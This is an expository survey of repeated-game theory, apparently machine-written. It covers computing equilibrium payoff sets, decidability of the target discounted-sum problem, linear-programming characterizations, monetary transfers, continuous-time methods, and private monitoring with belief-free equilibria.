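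The resulting sequence need not be an equilibrium path. In the running prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.7, suppose the target is (0.2, 0.2). Mutual cooperation has the largest weight, so the procedure starts with it. This leaves both players with a continuation payoff of (0.2 − 0.3)/0.7, or about −0.14. That is below their minmax payoff, so they would rather defect. Fudenberg and Maskin's fixed sequences avoid such low continuation payoffs by combining short cycles of actions whose averages are all close to the target, but their proof does not establish how high δ must be.

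*Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) replaces this step with one that gives an explicit bound on δ. A set S is self-accessible if every x in S equals (1 − δ)c + δy for some payoff vector c of a pure action profile and some y in S. Continuation payoffs can then stay in S forever. Small balls have this property when δ is high enough. Playing c today moves the continuation payoff directly away from c, so when x is near the edge of the ball, the players choose a c beyond that edge to move the continuation payoff back towards the centre. If the whole ball lies above the minmax payoffs, so does every continuation payoff. The bound on δ comes from a small optimization problem. An explicit bound matters in applications because a theory of cooperation that needs δ = 0.7 is much more plausible than one that needs δ = 0.9999.

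For impatient players, it is hard even to determine which average payoffs are possible. Suppose the only payoffs are 0 and 1. By Sorin's result, players can reach every average between 0 and 1 when δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is below 1/2, a sequence that starts with 0 has an average of at most δ, and one that starts with 1 has an average of at least 1 − δ, so no sequence has an average strictly between δ and 1 − δ. Repeating this argument from each later period removes the middle of every remaining interval. At δ = 1/3 the result is the Cantor set, the standard example of a fractal, which contains uncountably many points but no interval.

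We can test a particular target x by computing the target for each later period. Today's payoff must be 0 if x is at most δ and 1 if x is at least 1 − δ. A target in the gap between δ and 1 − δ is impossible. At δ = 2/5, the gap runs from 2/5 to 3/5, and the next target is 5x/2 after a 0 and (5x − 3)/2 after a 1. Starting from 2/7, the next targets alternate between 5/7 and 2/7, so the payoff sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … yields 2/7 exactly.

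Starting from 1/4, however, the targets are 5/8, 1/16, 5/32, 25/64 and so on. The first ten avoid the gap, but the eleventh, 4325/8192, falls into it, so 1/4 is impossible. These fractions never repeat, because the denominator doubles each time and the numerator stays odd. If another fraction of this kind could be reached, the test would run forever without confirming it.

### Questions that no known algorithm settles

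The general version of this question is the target discounted-sum problem. Given a rational discount factor, two rational payoffs and a rational target, does some infinite sequence of the two payoffs have a discounted sum exactly equal to the target? Such a problem is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer.

The problem arises directly in repeated games. Suppose player 1 always gets 0 and chooses in each period whether player 2 gets 0 or 1. Player 1 is indifferent among all actions, so with pure strategies every path of play is a subgame-perfect equilibrium path. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives player 2 exactly x is then the target discounted-sum problem. If player 1 could randomize, or the players had a public signal, the answer would be yes for every x between 0 and 1 at any δ.

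In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, a thesis posted online in 2026, Brice (2025) studies games on graphs, in which the players move among finitely many positions and collect payoffs as they go. Brice proves that, with discounted payoffs, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a specified interval is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem. This holds for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. Brice describes the decidability of the target discounted-sum problem as a long-standing open question. As in the example with 1/4, a program can eventually confirm that no equilibrium meets the bounds if none does, but no known method is certain to recognize when one exists.

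Players who care only about their long-run average payoff are much easier to analyse. For them, Brice shows that the question about subgame-perfect equilibria is NP-complete, so a program can always answer it, though this may take a very long time in large games. Discounting makes the problem harder because every later payoff has to fit exactly and the order of payoffs matters, whereas a long-run average depends only on their frequencies.

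The difficulty in these results concerns exact payoffs and players who neither randomize nor share a signal. A program can compute the discounted average of any path to within any margin of error from finitely many periods, because the later periods have negligible weight. An economist who wants to know whether a cartel can earn about 90 per cent of the monopoly profit does not face the target discounted-sum problem.

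### Finding a single equilibrium

Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and with two players it is easy to find one. Littman and Stone used the idea behind the folk theorem in 2005 to design an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of a two-player repeated game, as Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) recount in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*. By contrast, finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game is hard even with two players. That problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but that computer scientists do not expect any fast general method to solve.

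With three or more players, finding an equilibrium of the repeated game can be as hard as finding one of a one-shot game. Christian Borgs and colleagues showed in 2010 how to turn any one-shot game with two or more players into a repeated game with one extra player, so that an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game can easily be extracted from one of the repeated game. Their result applies unless δ is extremely close to 1 relative to the size of the game.

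The folk theorem's strategies use the punishers' minmax actions, which are hard to compute when two or more punishers randomize independently. If the punishers could coordinate on a signal that the punished player cannot see, a linear program would find the harshest punishment quickly.

Halpern and colleagues use this fact to get around the result. They assume that secure public-key encryption exists and that the players are computers that have limited running time and can remember earlier calculations. The players follow a fixed sequence of actions until someone deviates. The others then use their actions in the game to send one another encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. From this number they generate a shared sequence that looks random to the deviator, and they use it to coordinate their punishment. The deviator could in principle break the code and predict the punishment,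 but not within the available running time. Under these assumptions, an algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game.

Limiting the length of the punishment makes the threats credible, much as in Fudenberg and Maskin. Encryption adds a complication because subgame perfection applies after every history, including those where a player has already published an encryption key. For any published key, some program has the matching secret built in, and a victim who happened to use that program could exploit the secret. The players therefore change keys often enough that breaking any one of them gains little.

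Halpern and colleagues accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues and dispute only its significance. They argue that if the difficulty of finding equilibria matters because real players have limited computing power, then we should also limit the deviations those players can compute. This is a fair point about what such players can achieve. However, their algorithm finds one approximate equilibrium, under a different definition of equilibrium, rather than computing V(δ), and its punishments can be harsher than the minmax payoff allows.

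## Where a better description exists, and where even the recursion fails

In 2016, Hörner and Takahashi wrote of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's 1990 paper that "no paper has managed to improve on its fixed-point characterization". In 2022, Sugaya and Wolitzky still saw "few general results" beyond it. Both remarks concern perfect public equilibria of general games at a fixed discount factor. In these equilibria, players act only on signals that everyone sees.

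Recent faster algorithms solve the same equation. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) does not use it, but its result covers only patient players and does not determine the equilibrium payoffs at δ = 0.9. In its model, players agree on mixed actions but see only the actions that result. They keep testing whether the observed frequencies fit the agreement, and they punish forever once a test rejects it. Patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax this way, under equilibrium definitions that let them disregard very unlikely histories.

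Better descriptions exist for the patient limit, for games in which players can pay one another, and for some games in continuous time. The set equation does not apply when signals are private.

### One linear program for each direction

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1994 that the limit of the equilibrium set as δ approaches 1 comes from a family of one-period problems. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, restate the method and extend it. Take a direction λ and an action profile a. Choose a payoff vector v and continuation payoffs w(y), one vector for each public signal y, to maximize λ · v subject to three conditions:

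- vᵢ = (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ π(y | a) wᵢ(y) for every player i.
- No player can raise the right side by changing only his or her own action.
- λ · w(y) ≤ λ · v for every signal y.

The first two conditions come from the definition of B. The third replaces the unknown set of continuation payoffs with a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a line or plane through v.

The discount factor drops out of this problem. Write w(y) = v + x(y)(1 − δ)/δ, so that x(y) measures the reward or punishment after signal y on the scale of today's payoffs. The first condition becomes

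vᵢ = uᵢ(a) + Σ π(y | a) xᵢ(y),

and the third becomes λ · x(y) ≤ 0. The players therefore play the stage game once, with bonuses and fines xᵢ(y) added to their payoffs, and the weighted total of these additions may never be positive.

For each direction λ, let k(λ) be the highest value of λ · v over all action profiles, including mixed ones. Let Q be the set of vectors v with λ · v ≤ k(λ) for every λ. At every discount factor, Q contains all perfect public equilibrium payoffs. If Q has as many dimensions as there are players, the set of these payoffs converges to Q as δ approaches 1.

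Half-spaces are enough in the limit because patient players need only small rewards and punishments. A gain today has weight 1 − δ, so continuation payoffs need to vary only by an amount of that order. At that scale a smooth boundary is almost straight, so the set looks like a half-space from any point on its edge. At δ = 0.6, continuation payoffs have to vary much more, so the shape of the whole set matters.

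With perfect monitoring, the program quickly gives F*. In most directions the half-space allows punishments as harsh as necessary for any deviator, so k(λ) is the highest feasible value of λ · u(a). The exceptions are directions that put negative weight on one player i's payoff and none on the others'. In these directions, the third condition rules out any continuation payoff below vᵢ, so player i cannot be punished and must get at least a best-reply payoff, which is never less than mᵢ.

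### Signals that identify the deviator

The running prisoner's dilemma with a good and a bad public signal is a noisy example. With λ = (1, 1), the program maximizes the players' total payoff. A defection from mutual cooperation gains 1 and lowers the probability of the good signal from 0.9 to 0.3. To deter it, each player's x must be at least 5/3 lower after the bad signal than after the good one. The two players' x must add up to at most 0 after the good signal, so they add up to at most −10/3 after the bad one. The bad signal has probability 0.1 under mutual cooperation, so the total payoff is at most 2 − 1/3 = 5/3.

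No other action profile gives a higher total, even if the players randomize. Symmetric equilibria with a lottery after bad signals give each player 5/6 when δ ≥ 2/3. The program shows that no perfect public equilibrium, symmetric or not, has a higher total at any discount factor.

Here the bad signal does not show who defected, so the players have to punish both. Suppose instead that there is one good signal and a separate bad signal for each player. If both cooperate, the good signal has probability 0.8 and each bad signal has probability 0.1. A defection moves 0.4 of probability from the good signal to the defector's bad signal. The players can then set x so that whoever's bad signal appears gives up 2.5 and the other player receives it. If both cooperate, each player's expected transfer is 0. A defector expects to lose 0.4 · 2.5 = 1, exactly the gain from defecting. The x always add up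 to 0, so the total payoff stays at 2.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's 1994 folk theorem for public signals expresses this difference as rank conditions, which Hörner and Takahashi define. An action profile has *individual full rank* for player i if player i's different actions produce linearly independent signal distributions. It has *pairwise full rank* for players i and j if the distributions that either player can produce by changing actions include |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1 linearly independent ones, where |Aᵢ| is the number of player i's actions. This is the maximum, because both players' sets of distributions contain the one from the original profile. Pairwise full rank lets the players distinguish i's deviations from j's statistically.

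If F* has full dimension and every pure action profile has pairwise full rank for every pair of players, the set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs converges to F*. Weaker rank conditions also suffice. With two actions each, pairwise full rank requires three independent distributions, which two signals cannot provide. In the three-signal example, if both defections shift probability in the way just described, every action profile meets the condition. Patient players can then get as close to (1, 1) as they like.

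At a fixed δ, the equilibrium set also depends on the amount of noise. Kandori showed in 1992 that the set never shrinks when public signals become more informative, but the result does not measure how much it grows.

Fudenberg and colleagues also adapt the program to ask when patient players can reach an efficient payoff vector exactly. They restrict both the action profiles and the continuation payoffs to one face of the efficient frontier. If any payoffs survive, patient players can exactly reach every vector in the interior of the surviving set. After any history in these equilibria, no other feasible outcome is one that all the players would prefer to continuing the plan.

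### Fewer dimensions and several states

The original method requires a full-dimensional Q, so it does not cover the three-player matching game, in which all payoffs lie on a line. For that game, the program gives the whole segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), although no equilibrium gives a player less than 1/4. The error arises because the program lets players punish one player with continuation payoffs off the line that no outcome of the game can produce.

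Fudenberg and colleagues fix this by solving the program again with a fourth condition, which requires every w(y) to lie in the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains the previous answer. If the new answer has fewer dimensions than the previous one, they repeat the step. Each repetition removes at least one dimension, so the procedure soon ends.

In the matching game, continuation payoffs in the second round must lie on the diagonal. In the direction that lowers everybody's payoff, no player's continuation payoff may now be below v. Some player can always get at least 1/4 today, so v is at least 1/4. This round gives the segment from 1/4 to 1, and the procedure stops.

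The extended program also gives the right answer in a case where Wen's effective minmax payoff is wrong when players cannot observe one another's randomizing. Suppose players 1 and 2 receive the same payoff and player 3 receives the negative of that payoff. Player 3 chooses between two tables of payoffs for players 1 and 2.

| | Table A: left | Table A: right | Table B: left | Table B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
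| **Top** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If players 1 and 2 choose top and left and player 3 tosses a fair coin, neither player 1 nor player 2 can get more than 5/2 by deviating, which is Wen's bound. But player 3 strictly prefers table A to table B, because player 3's payoff is 4 lower in B. The others would have to compensate player 3 for choosing B, and that compensation comes out of the payoffs of players 1 and 2. As a result, patient players can hold players 1 and 2 to a payoff of 3 but no lower.

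*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) extends the method to games that move between states, provided that the limit set does not depend on the initial state. This holds, for example, if the players can never get stuck in one part of the game, whatever rule they use to choose actions in each state. The paper also proves a folk theorem, whose rank condition applies to the joint distribution of the signal and the next state because a change of state can be evidence of a deviation.

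Even in the limit, the set can have a complicated shape. *On the limit perfect public equilibrium payoff set* (Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, 2014) proves that it is a polytope, with finitely many corners, if players use only pure strategies. With mixed strategies, it is not always a polytope, even in two-player repeated games.

### When players can pay each other

The linear programs simplify the set equation by letting δ go to 1. If players can pay one another, a comparable simplification works at every δ. Goldlücke and Kranz (2011), in *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers*, add a stage before and after each round of play in which players can pay one another or destroy money. Everyone sees the payments, and nobody can be forced to pay.

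Payments allow the players to shift incentives to where they are needed. Kranz (2012), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, gives this example.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 2 | −3, 6 |
| **Defect** | 5, −1 | 0, 1 |

With grim trigger and no payments, player 1 cooperates if δ ≥ 0.2, but player 2 cooperates only if δ ≥ 0.8. At δ = 0.7, the players could instead make the agreement more attractive to player 2 by letting player 2 defect alone in every fourth period. With payments, they can cooperate in every period. From the second period on, player 1 pays player 2 an additional 1.5/δ per period, which changes their average payoffs from 4 and 2 to 2.5 and 3.5. Both are then willing to cooperate whenever δ ≥ 0.5. Adding the two original constraints gives 4 + 2 ≥ (1 − δ)(5 + 6) + δ(0 + 1), which simplifies to the same threshold.

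Payments also determine the shape of V(δ). Let U be the highest total payoff in any equilibrium and pᵢ player i's lowest equilibrium payoff. Payments before the first period can divide U in any way that leaves each player i at least pᵢ, since the others can punish player i with pᵢ for refusing to pay. If the players can also destroy money, V(δ) consists of all vectors with v₁ + … + vₙ ≤ U and vᵢ ≥ pᵢ for every player. This set is a right-angled triangle when there are two players, and for any n it is described by the n + 1 numbers U, p₁, …, pₙ.

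These numbers solve a much smaller version of the set equation. Consider pure strategies and perfect monitoring, and let hᵢ(a) again be player i's largest gain today from deviating from a. The players can use the profile a in equilibrium if and only if

(1 − δ)[h₁(a) + … + hₙ(a)] ≤ δ[U − (p₁ + … + pₙ)].

Only the totals matter, because payments can move slack from one player's constraint to another's. U is the highest total stage-game payoff among the usable profiles, and pᵢ is the lowest payoff player i can get from a best reply to a usable profile. The definition is still circular, because U and the pᵢ determine which profiles are usable. A computer can resolve this by starting with all profiles and dropping those that fail the condition.

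In the running prisoner's dilemma, both worst payoffs are 0. Mutual cooperation gives a total payoff of 2, and the gains from deviating also total 2, so the players can sustain it if 2(1 − δ) ≤ 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Below 1/2, V(δ) is the point (0, 0). At 1/2 and above, it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Without payments, V(0.6) was only a segment. To reach (2, 0) at δ = 0.6, player 2 pays 2.5 to player 1 at the start, which lowers player 2's average payoff by 0.4 · 2.5 = 1, and both then cooperate forever.

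The method also works with public signals, although finding the payments may then require a linear program. With the two-valued signal from before, both players destroy 5/3 after each bad signal. This lowers U to 5/3 and raises the threshold to δ ≥ 2/3.

Goldlücke and Kranz also solve Abreu's duopoly with low, medium and high outputs for every discount factor.

| Discount factor | Highest total payoff | Lowest payoff for each firm |
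|---|---|---|
| δ < 1/4 | 14 | 7 |
| 1/4 ≤ δ < 1/3 | 18 | 0 |
| δ ≥ 1/3 | 20 | 0 |

Payments do little to help these firms sustain the best outcome, in which both choose a low output. Without payments, they can sustain it whenever δ ≥ 5/14, or about 0.36. A firm that deviates is punished by having to produce medium output for one period while the other produces high output, after which both return to low output. The main benefit of payments is that they allow a complete description of the set of equilibrium payoffs. Goldlücke and Kranz report that their algorithm solves games with more than 100,000 action profiles in less than a second, for all discount factors at once. For mixed strategies, it only approximates the set from inside.

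The simplification requires that players value money linearly and always have enough of it. Kranz considers this reasonable for firms and countries, and notes that even illegal cartels have used such payments. In the citric acid and lysine cartels, members that exceeded their sales quotas had to buy from their competitors in the next period. Kranz extends the method to games with several states, where n + 1 numbers for each state describe the equilibrium payoffs.

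### A differential equation for the boundary

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Actions in Continuous Time* (Sannikov, 2007) explicitly describes the boundary of the set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs with a differential equation, for any discount rate r. In its model, two players choose actions continuously and see public signals whose drift depends on those actions. The signals also contain Brownian noise, the continuous-time version of a random walk.

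The equation comes from two movements that must cancel. Let w be a point on a curved part of the boundary, N the outward unit normal at w, and a the action profile played there. If u(a) lies beyond the boundary, the players are getting more now than their average of w, so their continuation payoffs must fall, moving inward at the rate rN · (u(a) − w).

The continuation payoffs must also respond to the signal, or nobody would have a reason to choose a. Brownian noise fluctuates so violently that any response across the boundary would carry them out of the set at once. All of the response must therefore run along the tangent, shifting payoffs from one player to the other. Let s be the smallest response of this kind that deters deviations. Random movement along the tangent of a curved boundary leads outward at the rate κr²s²/2, where κ is the curvature, or 1 divided by the radius of the circle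 that fits the boundary at w. The two rates are equal if

κ = 2N · (u(a) − w)/(rs²).

The boundary uses whichever action profile makes the right side largest. The differential equation depends only on the current point and the tangent direction, so a computer can trace the curve step by step. With the set equation, finding any one point requires the whole set of continuation payoffs. The differential equation also gives the equilibrium strategies, in which the continuation payoffs move along the boundary as the signal arrives. *Corrigendum to "Games With Imperfectly Observable Actions in Continuous Time"* (Hashimoto, 2010) corrects an error in the proof of one lemma by adding a harmless assumption.

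An ordinary differential equation can describe a curve but not a surface, so the method is limited to two players. Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, allow any number of players, but prove a limit theorem instead of tracing the boundary. They also find that equilibrium payoffs depend on the signal's informativeness and the discount rate r only through the ratio of informativeness to √r, so doubling the informativeness has the same effect as dividing r by four.

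The purely local description fails if some news arrives suddenly. Bernard (2023), in *Continuous-Time Games with Imperfect and Abrupt Information*, considers two partners who see occasional scandals and a noisy stream of revenue. Each partner gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 4 and the other gets −1. Scandals arrive at rate γ if both work and 17γ if one shirks.

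Suppose the partners rely on scandals alone to keep both working, with r = 5. A shirker gains 2 and raises the arrival rate by 16γ, so each scandal must lower both continuation payoffs by 5/(8γ). Even if both work, these punishments reduce each partner's payoff by 1/8 on average, to 1.875. The punishment cannot exceed 1.875, because a drop of that size already leaves a partner with 0, the payoff from permanent shirking. Scandals can therefore keep both partners working only if γ ≥ 1/3. If γ is lower, scandals carry too little information to sustain joint effort.

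After a scandal, the continuation payoffs jump to another part of the set, so its whole shape matters again. Bernard therefore uses the recursion again. It starts with all feasible payoffs above the minmax. Each round holds fixed the set into which payoffs may jump and solves a differential equation for a new boundary. The resulting sets shrink to the equilibrium set, much as they do when B is applied repeatedly.

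### Why private signals break the recursion

Even with public signals, the set equation can leave out some equilibrium payoffs. It covers only strategies that depend on the public history alone, but a player who randomizes also knows which action they took, which can help them interpret a public signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite 2006 work by Kandori and Ichiro Obara in which players who use this private information do better at a fixed δ than any perfect public equilibrium allows. The difference disappears when players use pure strategies.

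The recursion fails if each player sees only a private signal. It works when the players share a history, because whatever they plan to do next is then an equilibrium of the original game. But when signals are private, each player's plan depends on something the others have not seen. Player 1 has to guess player 2's history, and player 2 has to guess what player 1 has guessed. The remaining game includes these beliefs, which depend partly on past strategies, so it is no longer a copy of the original. Sugaya and Wolitzky credit Kandori (2002) with observing that the equilibrium set therefore loses its tractable recursive structure.

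Familiar strategies can fail when players see only private signals of each other's actions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player's signal of the other's last action is wrong with probability 0.1, and the two errors are independent. Both players plan to cooperate in the first period, then cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. If player 1 sees a bad signal after the first period, it must be an error, because player 2 was certain to cooperate. Player 1 therefore believes that player 2 saw a good signal with probability 0.9, the same as after a good signal. Since player 1 expects the same behavior from player 2 after either signal, player 1 cannot strictly prefer to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one.

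### Equilibria that do not depend on beliefs

One solution is to make players indifferent, so that they don't need to guess the opponent's private history. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever that history is. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki built such equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma in 2002, and Ely, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski developed the general theory in 2005.

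Here is one for the running prisoner's dilemma with the same 10 per cent error rate and δ = 0.9. Each player is privately in one of two states, cooperating in the first and defecting in the second. A cooperating player who sees a bad signal switches to defecting with probability 0.278. A defecting player who sees a good signal switches to cooperating with probability 0.833.

Suppose player 2 is in the cooperative state. Player 1 could gain 1 today by defecting, but this raises the probability that player 2 switches by 0.8 · 0.278, or 0.222. The switch would lower player 1's continuation payoff from 0.875 to 0.375. The expected loss is 0.9 · 0.222 · 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the gain of 1 multiplied by 1 − δ. If player 2 is defecting, cooperating lowers player 1's payoff today by 3, and the higher probability of 0.833, in place of 0.278, exactly offsets this. Player 1 is therefore indifferent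 between cooperating and defecting in both cases, and doesn't need to know player 2's state to choose.

Player 1's payoff is 0.875 if player 2 starts out cooperating and 0.375 if player 2 starts out defecting. The players can reach every pair of payoffs between these two values by randomizing over their initial states. The same construction works at any δ ≥ 15/17 (about 0.88).

This restores a simpler recursion, since each player's continuation payoff depends only on the opponent's state, but the set of equilibrium payoffs is smaller. With an error rate of ε, the best payoff in this construction is 1 − ε/(1 − 2ε), and more patience does not raise it. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski found that belief-free equilibria cannot support a folk theorem in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, even as the noise vanishes.

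### What is known about all equilibria

Belief-free equilibria show that some payoffs are possible, but ruling payoffs out requires bounds that hold for every equilibrium. In 2017, Sugaya and Wolitzky gave a condition under which such a bound exists for two-player games at a fixed δ. They replace the private signals with perfect monitoring and add a mediator who can send the players private messages. The resulting game has a recursive structure again, and its efficient frontier bounds the equilibrium payoffs of the original game.

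Their 2022 lower bound on the distance between equilibrium payoffs and certain corners of the feasible set also measures how noise and impatience combine. Let p(y) be the probability of a signal y under the prescribed actions and p′(y) its probability after a deviation. The measure of precision is

χ² = Σ p(y)[(p′(y) − p(y))/p(y)]²,

taken at the action profile where it is largest. For patient players with a fixed signal structure, the distance cannot shrink noticeably faster than the square root of (1 − δ)/χ². If a private signal of the other player's action is wrong 10 per cent of the time, χ² is about 7.1, and if it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, about 0.17. To keep this ratio the same with the worse signal, 1 − δ would have to be about 43 times smaller. The result holds only once the players are patient or the signals precise enough, so it does not provide a ready number for a particular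 game at δ = 0.9.

Sugaya proved in 2022 that the folk theorem still holds in the limit, as players become patient, for almost all games with private monitoring if each player has enough different signals. According to Capitaine and colleagues, the proof uses long review phases, and the players communicate through their actions to coordinate punishments.

Long reviews help because errors average out. With an error rate of 10 per cent, a player who cooperates for 1,000 periods causes about 100 false alarms, and almost never more than 150. A player who defects in 100 of those periods causes about 180 alarms. If the opponent punishes only after more than 150 alarms, a player who always cooperates loses very little, and one who defects this often almost always gets caught. Sufficiently patient players still care about a punishment 1,000 periods away, but at δ = 0.9 it has practically no weight.
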